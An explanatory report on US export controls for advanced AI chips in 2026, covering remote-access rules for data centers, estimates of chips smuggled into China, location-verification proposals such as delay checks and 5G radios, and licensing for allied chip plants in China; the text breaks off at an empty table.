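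The limit appears to apply to all covered customers together. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data center. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put an operator over the limit, although each alone would be well under it.

The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule itself would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Texas.

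### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which use a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be purely digital. For example, if a cloud company offers a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Indonesia as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit. Cloud companies commonly connect their sites this way, so Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

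The control also covers indirect use. If a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owner rents chips from a data center to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company counts as having access to the computing power. The data center would have to know what its customer's clients had ordered.

The following examples assume that the seller knows the facts and that nobody is on a US list.

| Buyer | Users of the computing power | Does the sale need a license? |
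|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company in Johor | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| American cloud company in Johor | American companies | No, but the seller must file monthly reports |
| American cloud company in Johor | Chinese companies, on 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the Chinese customers |
| German cloud company in Frankfurt | Chinese companies, on 300 of its 2,000 H100s | No |
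| German cloud company in Frankfurt | Chinese companies, on 1,000 of its 5,000 H100s | Yes, because of the Chinese customers |
| Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company | Its own staff | Yes, because of the parent company |

BIS decides applications under the data center control case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

### The exception for recommendation systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not require a license under the data center control if the computing power serves only these "commercial recommender systems" and the seller reports the arrangement. BIS reasoned that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced models.

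The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. These systems cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could use the exception for chips that rank TikTok videos, but not for chips that run a chatbot or a ranking system that also writes a summary of each video.

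Checking this will be hard, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator that rents out whole servers may not know what its customer is running. It could require the customer to sign a promise, but the cases in Singapore and Taiwan show that this does little to stop a determined buyer from lying.

### What sellers must find out

BIS now expects a company that sells servers to a data center, such as Dell, to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of them. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the export controls through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight notes that this expectation appears to extend the inquiry from ownership to control, so a data center may have to investigate a Singaporean customer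 whose Chinese founder holds few shares but runs the company.

If a data center refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the matter first. The rule for data centers that cannot provide the information may have its greatest effect in Malaysia. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post (*Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026) that confidentiality agreements cover most operators' dealings with their clients. Some operators provide colocation, supplying the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Tan said these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

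A seller that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that any later switch to a restricted use will need permission from BIS. If the operator of a Frankfurt data center buys 1,000 H100s and starts renting them to a Chinese company two years later, the operator will need a license, even if another company imported the chips.

### The 90-day deadline

A data center that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies before the rule must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19) to keep doing so. Applying by that date is not enough, so the operator depends on how quickly BIS processes its application.

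The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's lawyers think it is reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's lawyers add that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data center would violate by continuing to operate without a license. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", so the data center would keep its current chips but might be unable to buy more.

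Operators are confused about what to do. An executive at a cloud company complained to the Financial Times, in a report CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, that there was no guidance on how to apply and described "sheer chaos in the region". Under the text of the rule, only a data center that wants to keep serving Chinese companies has to apply for a license, but the same report describes cloud companies obtaining one by proving that they have no restricted customers. Malaysia's government was still asking Washington for clarification in late November.

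### Whether BIS can regulate the rental of computing power

BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules, a position it took in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company that trains a model on servers in Johor receives the model but not the chips. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore question whether the export control statute authorizes every part of BIS's new rule.

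BIS's own lobbying supports this objection. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the statute to the remote use of controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, but BIS had told companies for years that it did not regulate this service.

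BIS replies that it is regulating the chips. It calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, because a seller already needs a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world. This is a strong answer for new sales, because a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and BIS has long required licenses that depend on how the buyer will use an item.

BIS's legal argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. When a data center in Johor signs up a Chinese customer, no chip moves. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the Export Administration Regulations define a transfer to include a change of use. But BIS's old opinions imply that the cloud company was the user of its own machines, whoever rented time on them, so a challenger could argue that the use has not changed. Companies can still bring only a few kinds of claims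 in court, including that BIS exceeded its authority.

### BIS's claim about past rentals

BIS also claimed in November that some rentals had needed licenses since 2023. It pointed to the words "for an entity" in the parent company test. In its view, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or if it remotely uses more than half of the data center's total computing power. BIS added that companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

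Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought 800 H100s in 2024 and a Chinese company rented 500 of them from the start. Those 500 chips have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, well below the new limit. But they are 62.5 percent of the data center's chips, so on BIS's reading the original sale would have needed a license if the seller knew of the rental plan.

Lawyers in the National Law Review mocked this as a ban that had supposedly always existed, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers called BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS's reading is most persuasive for purchases. A Chinese company that pays for chips and has someone else hold them is plainly trying to get around the test, and the regulation does use "for" instead of "to". Its claim about rentals is harder to accept, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention them and BIS had said in its own opinions that providing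 computing power was not an export.

Data centers and their suppliers must now choose between reporting conduct they believed was lawful and staying silent, which risks a larger penalty later. The claim could also affect Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, whose deposits with Megaspeed may have covered most of the cost of the hardware. If BIS decided that these payments made Apex an indirect purchaser, the sales might have needed licenses even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

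The rule also has an unusual origin. In its press release, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Nvidia's reported pause

About a week after the rule took effect, three people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had ordered its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. According to Loizos, in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused shipments for an unspecified period while it assessed whether its partners in the region met US requirements. Nvidia declined to comment to the Financial Times,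 and Dell and Super Micro did not respond.

A pause in shipments is a predictable response to the rule, because stopping all of them is easier than deciding which ones are safe. Nvidia and the server makers need a license for most customers in these countries, and BIS will presume they have knowledge of a prohibited use if a data center cannot describe its own customers.

The amount of business at risk is uncertain. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier, but that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote data centers like those in Southeast Asia supply about 24 percent of China's AI computing power.

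Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to supply advanced computing power to ByteDance. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project and that ByteDance might drop the deal. Neither company responded to the newspaper.

### Johor's data centers

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 of them were operating in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). About 60 percent of the country's data centers are in Johor. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

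Estimates of how much Johor depends on Chinese customers differ widely. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the state's computing capacity. But a person familiar with DayOne, a data center operator in Malaysia, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors there, which the new control does not cover. Four of DayOne's five largest customers were from outside Asia. The 90 percent figure may refer only to AI computing, or it may be too high. Lee Ting Han, the Johor official in charge of investment, did not know how much capacity Chinese companies had leased.

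The effects will probably be uneven. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to remain strong but shift toward American customers, who can still receive chips without a license. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expected chip orders for data centers already under construction to stay largely intact for six to 12 months, but made that forecast before the reports of Nvidia's pause. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

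A banker in Kuala Lumpur who finances data centers said his institution had already put new deals on hold and expected the industry to need three to six months to get more clarity. Even a three-month wait would end after the February deadline for operators to obtain their licenses.

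## Counting diverted chips and checking where chips are

The license rules of November 2026 depend on sellers and officials finding out where chips end up, which has been hard even years after a sale. According to the most detailed public estimate, smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

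That range comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, usually through a dealer. It could therefore estimate the number of smuggled chips once from known cases of diversion and again from the Chinese market, then compare the results.

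Epoch listed 12 diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or reporters had described, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's sales to Company-1 | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming, charged in the same Singapore case | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
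| Eight smaller cases | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Most of these are allegations, and the two largest, which make up about nine-tenths of the total, are uncertain. Prosecutors have not said exactly how much of Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases reached China, so Epoch assumed a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The Megaspeed figure is the gap Bloomberg found between trade records and Nvidia's count. Nvidia says it later located those chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch's range for that case starts at zero.

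Epoch then made two corrections, assuming that about 80 percent of what the allegations claim is accurate and that investigators and reporters had detected only about 25 percent of all diversion. It based the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch expects a higher detection rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments.

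A rough version of the calculation shows where most of the uncertainty comes from. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Then

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's own simulations, which draw each uncertain number at random many times, gave a median of 530,000 for the diversion side. In the rough version, a detection rate of 10 percent would raise the answer to about 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would lower it to 191,000. These results are close to the ends of Epoch's range, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's main text gives 10 and 80 percent as the limits for the detection rate, but one of its footnotes puts the upper limit at 60 percent.

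### The evidence from Chinese dealers

Selling US-restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, a method that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had used for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the estimate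 to about 143,000. Its full estimate for 2024, which also uses evidence about diversion, is 169,000.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged the resale and diversion estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain actual quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both estimates include a small chance of very high totals, and averaging them raises the median.

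Averaging also narrowed the range, but this is fully justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. The two sides share five cases and rely on some of the same newspaper investigations.

### A third of China's computing power

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. With another 660,000 obtained through smuggling, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the total. Their share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range of smuggling estimates and more than half at the high end.

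By contrast, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. The smuggled chips would be only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the chips covered by the allegations in Epoch's list alone equal about a quarter of what China got by other means. Nvidia's description would be fair only if most of those allegations were wrong.

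Two earlier estimates are lower but fall well within Epoch's range. Grunewald and Fist put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved 452,000 H100-equivalents in all. The agreement is weak confirmation because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale model follows the CNAS method.

Newer allegations suggest that much diversion had gone undetected. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million in AI servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The later allegation is that Alice Huang helped move about 240,000 chips, which, if true, would be more than in all the cases on Epoch's list combined.

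### Why C4ADS counted far fewer

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips it could trace in documents. It searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, or roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases were part of much larger contracts and went through companies without credentials.

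The university chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's median.

The two totals differ so much mainly because C4ADS counted only chips named in records, while Epoch extrapolated. The $11 million shipment of "storage chassis" that reached Shanghai Kezhan from Malaysia was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments C4ADS counted combined, but a search for Nvidia product names would miss it. Large diversion schemes depend on such false descriptions. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They are more useful for showing routes, including those through India and Vietnam, which have not featured in the big criminal cases.

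### What sellers can find out

In May 2025, BIS published guidance for sellers of advanced chips. Its red flags include a customer that had received no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, and a data center that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers it is buying. Another red flag, from BIS's general guidance, is an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that sellers also must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

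These checks work best against new companies with no real business. The power check, for example, should have stopped Flying Tiger's order in Taiwan. Checks before a sale are much weaker against an established company that decides to resell later, and documents are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use software to search corporate filings for hidden owners. They rate this as moderately effective but note that the software cannot monitor chips after delivery.

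Due diligence can also fail because employees help the smuggler, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases. A US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay insiders to come forward. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill had passed the Senate but still needed a House vote. Tips have already helped investigators, including one that led agents to the warehouse in Operation Gatekeeper.

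### End-use checks

An inspector who visits a data center can see things that documents don't show, but BIS has few inspectors. In the early 2020s it had around a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would not fully close the gap. They therefore propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections, a system that does not yet exist.

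Inspectors also need to know how many chips a site should have. BIS's records show how many chips a seller has shipped to a customer over time, not how many are at each site. Only the large data centers that BIS has approved in advance as validated end users have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Even without an inventory, an inspector would notice if a building that should hold thousands of servers had room for only a few hundred.

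Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, besides the use of dummy servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, look for tampering on the labels and test that the machines run. A powered-on chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, which is much harder to copy than a label.

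Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, because software can now generate a false live feed. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Visits also cover only the places inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s. A cloud company could likewise pass an inspection at one data center and divert chips from a warehouse it never disclosed.

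### Serial numbers and surprise returns

Tracing a serial number, as Gigabyte did with the Shanghai rack, works only after someone has found the machine and read the number.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to use serial numbers before anything goes missing. BIS would set up a registry of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a share *f* of a company's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance that at least one request falls on a missing chip is

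1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were gone, 30 requests would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were gone, the chance would be 26 percent. The method would therefore detect large-scale diversion but often miss smaller amounts.

The extra work for data centers should be modest, since they already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing center found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. A smuggler might be able to meet the deadline even with a chip installed in southern China, if he could remove it from its server quickly, because a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Owners might also put a missing chip's number on another chip, so embassy staff would need training to spot fakes.

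### Measuring the distance to a chip

Delay-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied.

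Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 kilometers away by fiber. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. The operator can therefore rule out that the chip is in China without a physical inspection.

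A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. Network congestion can delay a reply from Johor, and an owner can add delay on purpose, so a reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, an area that includes Hong Kong. If a verifier accepted 30-millisecond replies because ordinary internet connections in Malaysia are sometimes that slow, smugglers could keep a chip in Hong Kong, connect it to Malaysia by a fast, very direct private line, and still answer in time.

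Avellar and Grunewald suggest closing this gap by placing many landmark servers near countries where diversion is likely and registering each chip at a particular site. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a basic prototype on the H100. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighboring data centers.

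The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so a chip stolen during shipping would show up only as one that never reported. An owner could block a chip from responding. A missing response would have to count as a warning sign and prompt a visit, but inspectors are in short supply. Hackers who took over a landmark server could also falsify the measurements.

### Putting a 5G radio beside the chip

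*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Texas A&M University, proposes putting a mobile radio in the same package as the AI chip to remove delays that smugglers could use to hide the chip's location. A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G network at each approved data center. The chip would answer location checks over that network, and its reply would never pass through the owner's software or computers.

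A smuggler could still move the chip and send its traffic back by fiber to the approved site, which adds about 10 microseconds per kilometer. The distance that such a relay can hide depends on the gap between the slowest honest reply the verifier accepts and the fastest honest reply:

hidden distance = 100 km × (slowest accepted − fastest honest reply, in milliseconds)

The researchers simulated 20,000 checks on ordinary 5G and on a low-latency version meant for uses such as remote surgery. They set the limit so that 99.9 percent of honest replies would pass.

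| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Estimated hidden distance | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay distance at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

Ordinary 5G fails because a device has to wait its turn to transmit. A relayed message often arrives in time for the same turn as an honest one, so the wait hides the extra delay. The verifier rejected only 0.4 percent of relayed replies at 1,000 kilometers with ordinary 5G, but 99 percent at 250 kilometers with low-latency 5G.

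The system can also stop the chip from computing. An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, which times signals over power lines, would erase the chip's key after a failed check. When the researchers applied that rule to their own data, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, because one honest reply in a thousand is too slow. They replaced it with short-lived permits that the chip renews with each successful check. Honest chips then never stopped for more than one check. The verifier also flagged any chip that failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks, which caught all 20 relayed chips at 100 kilometers and 14 of 20 at 50 kilometers.

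These results come from a simulation of one chip on an otherwise idle network, while a large data center would have thousands of chips. The simulation did not include how the verifier would confirm with the phone company that a chip is connected to the right cell. The results also depend on the phone company's network settings, and slower ones let a smuggler hide a relay of nearly 1,000 kilometers. Most importantly, the radio has to be in the package from the start, so the scheme could not cover chips already abroad.

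### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free software tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool, which was optional at launch, could show which country a chip was in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to use the tool. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

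The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had not disclosed any penalties for ignoring it.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the software and can turn it off or remove it. Nvidia can partly make up for this weakness by treating chips that stop reporting as suspicious and refusing to sell more to their owner. This would put pressure on a cloud company that wants to keep growing, but very little on a front company that plans to buy once, resell and disappear. The requirement would also miss buyers that are not cloud companies unless Nvidia extends it to them.

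### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defense bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

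The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. The department could choose on-site audits, company attestations or signals from the chip, so the mechanism would not have to be location tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department could waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

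How much the law would achieve therefore depends on what Commerce picks. Attestations would add little to the signed promises that smugglers already break. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which would give owners time to hide evidence. That concern is reasonable given the dummy servers, although the quoted text would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits. The requirement would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already running in Johor while they stayed there.

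### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having said that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The fund also objects to the industry's demand for proof at global scale before any mandate, arguing that nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible, although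 a tool for honest customers is much easier to build than one that resists a determined smuggler.

Security is a more serious concern. In August 2025 Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch. If thousands of data centers depended on permits from one verifier, an attacker who disabled the verifier could stop them all, and the Texas A&M design has this weakness. The argument is weaker against a delay check, which only needs the chip to sign a number with a key it already has. The early draft of the Chip Security Act barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that passed committee does not require remote shutdown.

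Privacy depends on what the chip reports. A delay check reveals a chip's identity and approximate location, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as not invasive. Monitoring software can also reveal how many chips a company runs and how heavily it uses them. A cloud company may not want to share that information with its supplier or US officials. Supporters reply that chips already report their temperature and power use, but a customer that sends such data to its own engineers has not agreed to send it to the US government. A mandate limited to identity and location would address most of this objection.

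Buyers may also lose trust in American chips. In July 2025, after US lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Customers in other countries could suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company can do other things too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Buyers who now need a license may well accept tracking to get a faster answer, especially if the alternative is a weaker Huawei chip that is hard to get.

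Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring each advanced chip to verify its license before it could go online. That would raise the security objection again in full, and it would also take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that hardware enforcement features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

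## Allied chip plants in China and the tools they need

The United States also controls exports of the machines that make chips, because China would need fewer smuggled processors if its own factories could make enough good ones. But some of the most advanced chip plants in China belong to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC, which also supply American AI companies. Washington has had to decide how much equipment those plants may receive.

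### What the plants make

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND, memory that keeps its data without power and that data centers use for storage. SK Hynix makes DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, in Wuxi. It also makes NAND in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel for $9 billion in 2020. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes 16 nm and 28 nm logic chips, some of them for Chinese designers. Those designers' 16 nm orders are now subject to the foundry rules of November 2026.

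Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC went to China because Chinese factories assemble most of the world's phones and laptops, and because local governments offered land and subsidies. Industry estimates in recent years have put Xi'an at roughly 35 to 40 percent of Samsung's NAND output, and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. Nanjing provides only about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity, so the South Korean companies have far more to lose than TSMC. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that demand from AI data centers has made the older types of memory they produce there attractive again.

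A memory plant needs new machines as well as spare parts, because memory makers compete on the cost of storing each bit. NAND makers cut that cost by stacking more layers of memory cells, which requires machines that can etch deeper holes and coat their walls evenly. DRAM makers shrink the cells, and the newest generations need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for some layers. A plant that receives only spare parts can keep making its current chips, but those chips lose value as rivals introduce newer ones.

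The machines come from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers that specialize in different steps. Replacing one supplier's machine with another's often requires a plant to retune its whole process, which can take months.

### From a standing permission to annual licenses

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses for American tools bound for advanced chip plants in China. The original thresholds were logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and NAND with at least 128 layers. BIS first waived the requirement for foreign-owned plants, then made the waivers for South Korean-owned plants indefinite in October 2023 through its validated end-user program.

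The validated end-user program, which dates from 2007, lets suppliers send listed goods to a named facility without a license for each shipment. The committee that decides on Entity List additions also chooses these facilities. SK Hynix's Wuxi plant had been on the list since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an plant since 2013. Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) widened their permission to everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that Wuxi needed to make DRAM and Xi'an needed to make NAND, except EUV equipment. The exception barely affected Samsung, because NAND does not need EUV, but it limited how far SK Hynix could modernize Wuxi. The plants could use the goods only for civil purposes and only at the listed address.

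On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end the arrangement, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (BIS, 2025) gives competition as the reason, stating that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. BIS said it would license former participants to keep running their existing plants, but did not intend to license extra capacity or better technology.

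BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian plants from the validated end-user list, effective December 31, 2025. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose its status the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. BIS expected the removals to bring about 1,000 extra license applications a year.

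BIS avoided much of that paperwork by granting Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026, which cover certain equipment up to set quantities. TSMC said on January 1 that it had also received one for its Nanjing plant.

| Arrangement | Maintain | Upgrade | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
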